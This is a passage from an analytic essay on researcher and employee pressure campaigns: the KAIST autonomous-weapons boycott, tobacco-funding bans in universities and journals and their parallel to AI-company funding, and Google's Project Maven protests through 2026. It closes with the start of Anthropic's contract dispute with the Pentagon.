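Even if the pledge had driven SDI research off every campus, the work could still have continued elsewhere, as missile guidance research had after protests at MIT. In March 1969, during the Vietnam War, scientists and students there stopped work for a day to protest the military use of research. That autumn, demonstrators targeted MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. MIT renamed it the Draper Laboratory and in 1973 made it an independent non-profit company. Draper continued to design missile guidance systems, including the one for the Navy's Trident missiles.

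MIT stopped running a missile laboratory, as some protesters had demanded, but the research continued despite others' demands that it end. Hamblin (2016), in *Scientists who Collaborate with the Military*, notes that universities such as MIT cut official ties with laboratories dominated by the military but allowed informal connections to continue. MIT also kept Lincoln Laboratory, which depended on defense money for 98% of its work, according to the historian Sarah Bridger, cited by Wolfe (2015) in *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*.

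### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 KAIST and Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. According to C4Defence's *Artificial Intelligence Research Centre Set Up in Korea*, twenty-five KAIST researchers were to work there on four projects: an AI-based command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and a method of tracking objects. Hanwha wanted to finish all four by the end of the year.

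Korean media gave a more alarming description, reporting that the center would develop software for AI-based missiles and armed quadcopters (Meyer, 2018, *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*). The partners had encouraged this impression by announcing in a press release that they were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms, according to Park (2018) in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.

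Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, privately asked KAIST about the center's goals, but after more than a month he still did not have the assurances he wanted. On April 4 he and more than 50 other researchers from 30 countries published an open letter. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known people in the field. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the letter.

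The signatories declared they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to the university's projects. The boycott would end when KAIST's president gave assurances "that the Center will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". A United Nations meeting on such weapons was due to begin five days later, and Walsh hoped the boycott would add urgency to the talks.

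KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Shin Sung-chul, denied that the university intended to develop "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh still had some questions, but after consulting the other signatories he announced the end of the boycott on April 9.

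The KAIST boycott lasted five days, hardly long enough for anyone to turn down a visit or leave a project. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) described it as a "threatened" boycott, which is probably more accurate.

The boycott threat almost certainly led KAIST to make its promise. Walsh had already asked for assurances in private without success, and KAIST gave them the day after he went public. Few protests allow such a clear comparison between private requests and public pressure. It is less clear whether KAIST worried more about losing foreign partnerships or about newspapers around the world linking its name to "killer robots".

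### What KAIST gave up

The day after the letter appeared, KAIST said that it would continue its defense research and its work with Hanwha, Park reported. It announced no canceled projects, but it removed a news item about the center's opening from its website and described Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm" in a new press release. A month earlier, it had signed an agreement with the South Korean army to set up advanced combat development systems.

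Three of the four projects easily fit within the promise. An AI system can advise a commander, train a pilot or track an object while a person still decides whether to attack. The submarine is a harder case. Walsh doubted that people could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine, according to IFLScience's *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling for Boycott of South Korean University*. KAIST could answer that navigation software steers a vessel but does not choose its targets. Governments had not agreed on what "meaningful human control" meant, and the signatories had not asked for a definition, a list of projects or any right to check whether KAIST kept its promise.

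Shin's denial makes the concession look even smaller. KAIST gave up nothing if it had never intended to build such weapons. If it had, it may have dropped or changed a plan, but outsiders can't tell which plan. The promise still has some value, because KAIST's staff and foreign partners can quote it if the university ever announces a weapon of this kind. The boycott won everything the letter asked for, but it may have had no effect on the center's research.

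KAIST and Hanwha kept working together. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems and KAIST's graduate school of AI agreed to cooperate for three years, as Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. In 2021 KAIST signed an agreement with Hanwha's space business for a joint research center, and another agreement with the air force. KAIST was also one of more than ten partners in a defense AI agreement that Hanwha Systems signed in July 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. Hanwha Systems and Korea Aerospace Industries, which makes military aircraft, have also set up a center for AI and electronic warfare on the KAIST campus, as Chen described in *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center*.

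In May 2023 the South Korean army also moved its center for future technology from army headquarters to KAIST and expanded it from two divisions to five, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST*. One division works on manned and unmanned systems and another on AI and cyber operations.

None of these agreements by itself breaks Shin's promise, which covered only autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But they make it very unlikely that the boycott reduced military AI research at KAIST. If anything, the university's military ties grew in the following years.

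### Why KAIST answered and SDI did not

The AI researchers asked for much less than the physicists did. Walsh and the other signatories objected to Hanwha's record, including its links to cluster munitions, which a United Nations convention bans. But they did not ask KAIST to end the partnership, close the center or return any money, so Shin could satisfy them with a public statement. In terms of the replacement model, KAIST gave up almost nothing by conceding. The physicists wanted Congress to abandon a program worth billions of dollars a year, against the wishes of a president who had staked his reputation on it.

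KAIST also had more to lose from scientists' disapproval than SDI did. Times Higher Education ranked it 95th in the world and second in South Korea, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea". A university of that kind needs foreign visitors, joint papers and the respect of leading researchers, and the boycott put all of these at risk. SDI's managers would have liked prestige too, but they had a large budget and many inquiries from scientists who wanted funding.

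The breadth of the boycott probably added to the pressure. Crowder (2018) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to shun an entire university over one laboratory. Arkin's complaint is fair, because most people at KAIST had nothing to do with Hanwha. That also helps explain why the threat was so strong, since departments that got no benefit from the center would have lost visitors and collaborators and had good reason to complain to the president. Under the SDI pledge, by contrast, it was mostly the signers who gave something up.

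SDI could also replace people more easily than KAIST could. When a physicist refused a contract, Ionson could offer the money to an engineer in the next building. KAIST could not easily find substitutes for Hinton, Bengio and Russell, because so many researchers of similar standing had signed the same letter. But Hanwha could have found a substitute for KAIST. It began joint AI research with Korea University in 2022 (Park, *Hanwha Systems and Korea University Launch Industry-Academic Collaboration*), and the defense ministry set up its own AI research center in 2024 (The Korea Times, *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, 2024). If the signatories had forced KAIST to drop Hanwha, the projects might have moved elsewhere, as missile guidance work left MIT with Draper.

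The signatories had real power over KAIST but used it to get a promise that was easy to make. That same spring, Google's employees were demanding something harder, that the company stop work on the military contract Project Maven. Walsh's group could have asked KAIST to drop the submarine project, or to let outside researchers review the center's work each year. KAIST might well have refused, in which case the boycott would have lasted longer than five days and KAIST would have had to decide how much it valued these researchers' cooperation.

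## Bans on tobacco money in universities and journals

Some medical journals have refused research paid for by tobacco companies since 1995, so the effects are easier to judge than those of the five-day boycott of KAIST. These refusals made it harder for the companies to benefit from the reputations of Western universities and medical journals. They probably did little to reduce cigarette sales, which taxes, smoking laws and lawsuits affected much more. Some critics of AI companies now want universities to treat AI money with similar suspicion.

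### What the companies bought

In 1954 American cigarette companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to work closely with the people who protect public health. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes was falling. The companies also set up a research fund, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's.

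Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The grants still helped the companies. At a 1990 liability trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

The companies also paid to create doubt about the harm of passive smoking (breathing in other people's smoke). In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero quotes a 1978 report by the Roper Organization, a polling firm, which recommended that the industry respond to public worry by publicizing "credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. Ten years later, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists around the world who would "keep the controversy alive", according to the notes of an industry meeting in London.

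Lawyers and executives often chose which projects to fund. Law firms that represented tobacco companies paid for studies of genes, stress and low-protein diets, all of which might be partly blamed for disease.

Sometimes a company shaped the study itself. R.J. Reynolds started and largely controlled the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to smoke at work and at home. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond explain in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* (2007) that the study grouped workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. This made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home, a result the industry could use to argue against limits on workplace smoking.

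### Did the money affect the conclusions?

Barnes and Bero (1998) tested this in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews summarize earlier studies, so authors writing at about the same time could draw on much the same evidence. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who wrote or funded it.

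Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that authors with industry ties had about 88 times the odds of concluding there was no harm. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 477.

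This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger. Either way, the industry's money made the doubters look more numerous to readers than they were.

Findings on e-cigarettes also differ by funding source. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of tobacco-funded studies.

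Peer review is a poor defense against this kind of influence. Bero found no consistent link between industry funding and weak methods. A reviewer can check a study's methods, but usually can't tell whether the sponsor avoided a more awkward question or left another study unpublished.

### The University of California's compromise

Some research funders would not give grants to applicants who also took tobacco money. One was the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity funded by the tobacco companies' 1998 legal settlement.

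Several schools and departments at the University of California (UC) began refusing tobacco money on their own. Berkeley's School of Public Health argued that the money conflicted with its mission of protecting health. UC's president, Robert Dynes, objected that such bans infringed academic freedom. Under UC's rules, professors may accept money from any source that their conscience and university policy allow. The UC Office of the President said that a department therefore may not refuse a grant because of who is paying.

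In January 2007 the Regents, the University of California's governing board, considered a policy of refusing tobacco companies' money for tobacco-related research, according to Oakley (2007), the faculty's representative to the board. The UCSF Academic Senate's *Ballot on Tobacco Industry Funding Research* reports that faculty at the San Francisco campus voted 411 to 206 for a binding refusal. Only about a third of those invited voted, so the result mostly reflects the views of people with strong opinions.

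The Regents rejected the ban that September. At the time, UC researchers had 23 tobacco-funded grants worth $16 million, according to California Healthline's *UC Regents Reject Ban on Tobacco-Funded Research*. The Scientist's *UC rejects tobacco money ban* quotes the response of Stanton Glantz, a UCSF professor and longtime critic of tobacco funding: "It's not over yet."

The UC Regents adopted a review process instead of a ban. *Regent Policy 2309* (2007) requires at least three faculty members with relevant expertise to examine each proposal before a researcher can send it to a tobacco company. The campus chancellor must then approve it, and the university publishes the decision. The policy also stopped departments from adopting their own bans.

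This concession was procedural, since researchers could still take the money, but within six years the money had gone. The campaigner Glantz reported in *The entire 10 campus University of California is free of tobacco industry* (2013) that only two grants were left in October 2012, both from Philip Morris and due to end by July 2013. No campus had reported a new application.

The review may have discouraged researchers from applying, since few people would want to defend a tobacco grant publicly to their own chancellor. But Philip Morris USA also closed its main grant program for outside scientists around the start of 2008, so there was less money to apply for. The UC figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

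Tobacco money would also be harder to notice now. The Regents dropped the annual report on tobacco grants in 2014. In *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry*, the UC Office of the President warns campuses that some of the industry's subsidiaries are difficult to recognize.

### Journals that refused tobacco-funded papers

The American Thoracic Society's journals have refused tobacco-funded medical research since 1995. *PLoS Medicine* followed in February 2010. Its editorial *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers* (2010) argues that tobacco has no possible health benefit, so health research sponsored by a tobacco company is "essentially advertising".

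The editors had a practical reason too. Research funders usually pay the journal's publication fees, so publishing a tobacco company's study would have meant taking its money.

*PLoS Medicine* lost nothing by banning tobacco-funded papers, because it had published none since its launch in 2004. *PLoS ONE*, a much larger sister journal with the same policy, had published two.

The *BMJ* took longer to ban tobacco-funded research. Its editor, Richard Smith, resigned a professorship at the University of Nottingham in 2001 because the university had accepted money from British American Tobacco. But in 2003 he defended publishing a tobacco-funded study, writing that a ban "would be antiscience". Smith apparently saw a difference between taking a company's money and printing its results. His successors dropped that distinction in October 2013. *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*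 (Godlee, Malone and colleagues, 2014) announced that the *BMJ*, *Heart*, *Thorax* and *BMJ Open* would no longer consider tobacco-funded studies.

More journals adopted bans later, including the *Journal of Epidemiology*. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) explains the change by citing the journal's duty to prevent disease. The bans vary in scope. *The New International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health (IJERPH) Policy* (2018) excludes any author who accepts tobacco money, even for part of a salary. *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* barred tobacco company employees but not outside scientists paid by the companies, a gap that critics objected to in *Tobacco Control Continues to Work as Smoking Prevalence Declines*.

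### The academic-freedom objection

Opponents of the UC ban thought professors should decide for themselves whose money to take. Gawrylewski's *UC tobacco money ban delayed -- again* quotes Laurence Coleman, UC's vice provost for research, as saying that restricting faculty funding "would not be in the best interest of the university". Unlike the SDI pledge, a UC ban would have bound professors who disagreed with it.

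Supporters replied that academic freedom also belongs to a faculty as a group, which should be able to protect its own integrity. They added that a ban on tobacco money leaves professors free to study whatever they like with other money. This second argument is convincing when other money is available, but less so when only one industry will fund a researcher's subject.

Journal bans are harder to defend because they exclude finished work that may be correct. A tobacco company might be the first to show that a new product is less harmful than cigarettes. Godlee and colleagues considered this possibility and answered that the same few companies still market cigarettes and that editors often can't detect bias or misconduct. Some editors also asked why journals should single out tobacco when food and drug companies have interests of their own. The *PLoS Medicine* editors replied that food and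 medicines can be good for people.

I think the case for banning tobacco money is strong, mainly because the companies' own files show what they wanted from research. For an industry with no such record, UC's review of individual proposals would be a more reasonable place to start than a ban.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, Philip Morris International pledged $960 million over twelve years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which planned to support research on quitting smoking and on less harmful products. Many public health researchers thought the industry had done this before. CU Anschutz's *Why the Colorado School of Public Health will refuse Big Tobacco money* compared the foundation with the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the industry had set up to draw attention away from passive smoking.

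On January 25, 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada announced that they would not accept the foundation's money or work with it. Ellen MacKenzie, the dean at Johns Hopkins, organized the statement, which the Harvard School of Public Health (2018) published. *North American public health schools decline funding from tobacco funded foundation* (Dyer, 2018) reported that 19 schools had signed by early February. Deans in Hong Kong soon made a similar announcement. The deans were protecting their schools' independence and did not ask Philip Morris for anything.

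The foundation funded other researchers instead. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) found in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* that several literature reviews it had funded relied on tobacco-funded studies without telling readers who had paid for those studies.

In autumn 2023 Philip Morris ended the agreement with a final payment of $140 million. It had paid the foundation $407 million in all, less than half of what it had pledged, according to TobaccoTactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. The foundation announced it would take no more tobacco money, and in May 2024 it changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. In its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024), the World Health Organization still refused to work with the foundation.

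The refusals may have contributed to the split. Cliff Douglas, who became the foundation's president that autumn, had worked for the American Cancer Society and reportedly negotiated the break with Philip Morris before taking the job. The foundation probably could not have hired someone with that background while Philip Morris still funded it. But the company also saved about $550 million by leaving early and has not published its reasons.

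The foundation has shrunk since then, according to tax return figures in Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it's Shrinking* (2026).

| Year | Grants | Paid to grantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60 | $27.7 million |
| 2023 | 53 | $21.7 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $19.5 million |
| 2025 | 38 | $13.1 million |

The simpler of two explanations is that the foundation has lost its only large donor and is making its savings last. It had $115.4 million at the end of 2025, about $14 million less than a year earlier, and at that rate could continue for another eight years. Expose Tobacco, which campaigns against the industry, wonders whether more researchers are refusing the money.

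Some well-known institutions still accept grants from Global Action to End Smoking. In 2025 the foundation paid about $160,000 to Cornell University and $169,000 to Northwell Health, a large hospital group in New York. In November 2026 its home page described the foundation as independent and advertised a new grant to the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank.

### Effects on research and on smoking

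The bans have not stopped tobacco companies from funding science. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, searched a large database of journals and found 166 tobacco-funded papers from 2009 and 413 from 2021. Scientific publishing also grew over that period, but the share of papers funded by tobacco still rose, from 1.11 to 1.58 in every 10,000.

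Most of these papers were about chemistry, toxicology or agriculture, and fewer than 2% of the subject labels were for public health. China's state tobacco company funded 37% of the papers, over four times as many as Philip Morris. Western universities worked with tobacco companies much less than Chinese universities did. Braun and colleagues suspect that the Western universities were worried about their reputations.

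This fits the idea that refusals kept tobacco money out of Western health research, but it is weak evidence. The funding data begin in 2008, so they can't be compared with an earlier period. The companies had also avoided the topic of smoking's health effects when they were free to publish anywhere. And some tobacco funding passes through other organizations, so a database search would miss it.

Most of the decline in smoking came too early for the bans on tobacco money to have caused it. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 21% in 2006, the year before UC's decision. Higher taxes had raised cigarette prices, and in rich countries a 10% price rise typically cuts consumption by about 4%. Workplace smoking bans reduced daily consumption by more than 20% even among people who kept smoking.

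Lawsuits changed the companies' conduct more directly. In the 1998 settlement, the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and they raised their prices to help cover it. They also had to close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had stayed open despite scientists' refusals to take their money. Philip Morris soon started its own grant program, so the settlement displaced some of the funding rather than ending it.

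Courts also changed what tobacco companies said. Braun and colleagues note that as late as 1999 the companies maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had deceived the public and ordered them to publish corrections, which began to appear in 2017 after long appeals.

The lawsuits helped cause the bans by forcing the companies to release millions of internal documents, which showed how lawyers and executives had managed research. One *PLoS Medicine* editor had argued against a ban ten years earlier but changed his mind as evidence accumulated that the industry had distorted science.

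Scientists helped reduce smoking mainly through their research. Independent studies of passive smoking gave governments a reason to restrict smoking at work. Refusing tobacco money may have protected some of that research from the industry's influence. But the US Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that passive smoking caused disease, nine years before the American Thoracic Society's ban.

### Is AI money like tobacco money?

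Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to know how many computer scientists had financial ties to large technology companies. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Of the 149 professors whose research funding could be established, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Adding professors who had worked for a company or had graduate funding from one raised the figure to 125 of 148 (84%). Cook cited this 84% as the share of faculty who had received company funding, but it also includes past jobs and internships. It excludes 119 professors whose ties were unknown. If none of them had ties, the share would be 47%.

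The figures were higher for professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received company grants or awards, and 32 had some financial tie. But 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding (also 58%) had received company grants, so ethics researchers may have been funded at the normal rate for people who work on AI, rather than targeted as critics.

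Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie to the companies.

These figures show that such ties are common, but not that they change what researchers conclude. Testing that would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded authors, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse the companies of deliberate manipulation, and they point out that no lawsuit has forced the companies to release internal documents, as the tobacco cases did. The closest parallel they offer is a report that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, which is evidence about Google's employees rather than about professors with grants.

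They also admit to choosing the tobacco comparison partly for the disgust it provokes. Colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might influence research, and became more critical when tobacco came up. The comparison may teach well, but the disgust comes from what tobacco companies did, and readers can easily extend it to AI companies without asking for similar evidence.

### Where the comparison fails

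*PLoS Medicine* could ban tobacco-funded research without losing any papers. An AI conference that copied the strictest journal rules would lose almost half of its program, because those papers have an author from industry. It would also exclude many of the people who know most about how the largest models work.

Researchers who study AI depend on AI companies in a way that cancer researchers never depended on tobacco companies. AI companies control access to much of what scientists want to study, whereas anyone can buy cigarettes and test the smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla recognize this problem and suggest laws that would require companies to give independent academics access.

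AI also has many benefits, so the *PLoS Medicine* editors' main argument against tobacco does not apply. A grant to improve medical imaging or translation is not necessarily disguised advertising.

The tobacco comparison works better for research on whether a company's own products are safe, because the company has an obvious interest in the answer, as Philip Morris had in studies of passive smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla propose that people who study the social effects of AI should be financially independent of the companies, perhaps in departments separate from computer science. They would let companies keep funding technical work. They also want all researchers to disclose their funding, and universities to publish their positions on company money.

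### The Dutch letter and university rules

On June 27, 2025, a group of academics in the Netherlands asked their universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. Their statement, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (Guest, van Rooij and colleagues, 2025), had 31 initial signatories from at least nine institutions. They compared AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries and wrote that scholarly discussion should be free of the conflicts of interest that industry funding causes.

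Most of the letter is about AI in teaching. The signatories asked universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it from student assignments and stop repeating the industry's hype. Their request about money is the easiest to satisfy, because a university can reconsider a contract and still keep it. Tobacco companies paid universities, but some of the money the signatories object to is what Dutch universities were paying technology companies for products. Canceling those purchases would reduce the companies' sales, so it would be closer to a consumer boycott than to a refusal of grants.

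A university's existing rules can also prevent its departments from copying the tobacco bans. UC's rule against refusing grants because of their source also applies to other industries, so a computer science department at Berkeley could not vote to turn down all research money from Google or OpenAI unless the Regents told it to. Individual professors there can still refuse, as a few researchers elsewhere did with Google's money in 2021.

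## Google's military contracts and its staff, from Project Maven to 2026

In June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google promised not to renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. In April 2026 about 600 employees asked Google to refuse a new military agreement, and it signed within about a day. Unlike the professors who refused SDI money, these protesters already worked for the organization they wanted to change, so they had a lot of labor to withhold. But few resigned in either year, so lost labor can't explain why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026.

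### What Google did for the Pentagon

Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's first major attempt to get technology companies to supply AI for warfare. The US military's 1,100 drones recorded huge amounts of video. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts interpret the footage, so that it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. The software labeled buildings and other objects. It did not choose targets or order strikes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*.

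Google won its share of the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to the Virginia company ECS Federal, an arrangement that kept Google's name out of public view. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, assured colleagues that the Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval", according to emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned in the same exchange that the contract would be "red meat to the media".

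Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, later told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In her email, Black put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She also told colleagues to "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year" as Maven grew. The Intercept interpreted this figure as Google's expected revenue, though Black may have meant the whole program's budget.

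Maven could also lead to bigger contracts. Greene wanted to sell cloud services to the government, and the Pentagon was about to choose a supplier for JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. While Google worked on Maven, the Pentagon sped up the security certification that Google Cloud needed, which Black called "priceless".

### The protest of 2018

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the Maven contract in March 2018. In April, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*.

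Google described its work on Maven as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most of the employees who signed the letter against it had done so before the company could explain the project, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But people kept signing after the explanation. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when outside academics wrote in support of it, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May.

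The academics' letter came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars. They asked Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to end the contract and promise not to develop military technologies or use people's personal data for military purposes. They warned that systems like Maven were "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter in support of Google*. More than 700 academics had signed by June 1, and the number later passed 1,000. They wrote an open letter rather than joining a boycott like the one against KAIST that spring.

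About a dozen employees resigned in May. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of them had become "less and less impressed" over two months with how managers listened to objections. In Hirschman's terms, these employees tried voice first, then chose exit when voice seemed to fail.

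On May 31 The Intercept published Black's emails, which contradicted Greene's figure of $9 million. The next morning Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019.

Less than a week later, Google published AI principles. The company promised not to use AI for weapons, or for other technology mainly meant to injure people or help injure them, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

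The employees won part of what they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months, although they had wanted it to cancel the contract immediately. The principles also allowed military work that did not involve weapons, while the employees had wanted Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether. Still, Google made substantial concessions by giving up a contract it had expected to grow and putting a limit on its future business in writing.

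### Why Google gave way

Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She added that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Greene had some reason to tell employees that their pressure had worked, since she needed to calm them, though executives seldom admit this.

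Other evidence supports her account. The Pentagon was still interested in Maven, since one month after the story broke it gave the program another $100 million. Google's executives had expected the work to grow, and Amazon had also competed for it. Without the protest, Google would very probably have renewed the contract.

The resignations alone probably did Google little harm, because it could replace a dozen people. Managers may have feared that many more would follow at a time when AI researchers were scarce. Bad publicity probably worried them more. Li had raised that concern in September 2017, before any employee had objected, and urged her colleagues to protect Google Cloud's reputation for "Humanistic AI". The employees later kept the contract in the news for almost three months, whereas most of the boycotts King studied soon dropped out of the newspapers.

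In October 2018 Google also dropped its plan to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract. Black said the company "couldn't be assured" that the contract would fit its AI principles, according to *Google withdraws plans to bid for DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (Edwards, 2018). Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to give all the work to a single company, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*.

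Google was also unlikely to win the JEDI contract. It had less experience than Microsoft, IBM or Oracle with the older computer systems that government agencies use, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*. A company that expects to lose gives up little by withdrawing on principle, so JEDI is weaker evidence of the protest's influence than Maven. But the protest may have reduced Google's chances further, since a senior defense official described the dissent among its staff as "baggage".

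### Who took over Maven

The Pentagon had plenty of replacements for Google. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over its work. That November, Axios' *Big tech and startups are hungry for defense contracts* (2018) suggested that Google's hesitation "may be an anomaly rather than an omen".

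In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees that another technology company, which he did not name, would continue the work. According to The Intercept (2019), the new contractor would run part of Maven on Google's ordinary cloud servers, and Google had helped the Pentagon with the handover. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement. Google's engineers stopped building AI for Maven, but the company still rented out some of the computers it ran on.

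Palantir, the data analysis company that Belfield had thought harder to pressure than Google, later came to run Maven.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven had become central to the kind of targeting that the academics warned about in 2018. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

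The protest caused the Pentagon some trouble. In an internal memo dated June 28, 2018, the Pentagon admitted that it had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". Officials asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from the technology industry, to review the ethics of military AI. They also opened an AI center and made disaster relief its first major project. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the dispute interrupted talks inside the administration about telling weapons engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy allowed autonomous weapons.

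Chris Lynch, who recruited technical experts for the Pentagon, said the military would continue without the best companies if it had to, but he expected it to pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product. If he was right, Google's departure delayed Maven or made it less accurate for a time. But Lynch was trying to persuade engineers to help, so he had reason to exaggerate how badly the Pentagon needed them.

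### How Google returned to military work

Walker's 2019 email listed military work that Google still wanted, including cybersecurity, training and health care. In December 2022 the Pentagon replaced JEDI with a contract worth up to $9 billion, shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Splitting the contract met Google's objection to using a single supplier. Google also sold cloud and AI services to Israel under a contract called Project Nimbus.

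In February 2025, Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, where they had stood for six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and the company would now judge projects by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the harms.

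Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon agreement, objects that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. A company that weighs benefits and harms case by case can approve a weapons contract whenever it judges the benefits large enough. Google's old promises were much clearer, and staff could check a proposed project against them.

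Google still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after passing the first round. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google had set up such reviews after the Maven protest, so it may have kept part of that concession even after deleting its public promise.

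### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It was then the only AI contractor whose models ran on classified networks, according to Platformer. In late February the administration threatened to invoke a wartime production law or to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless the company gave in by Friday of that week.

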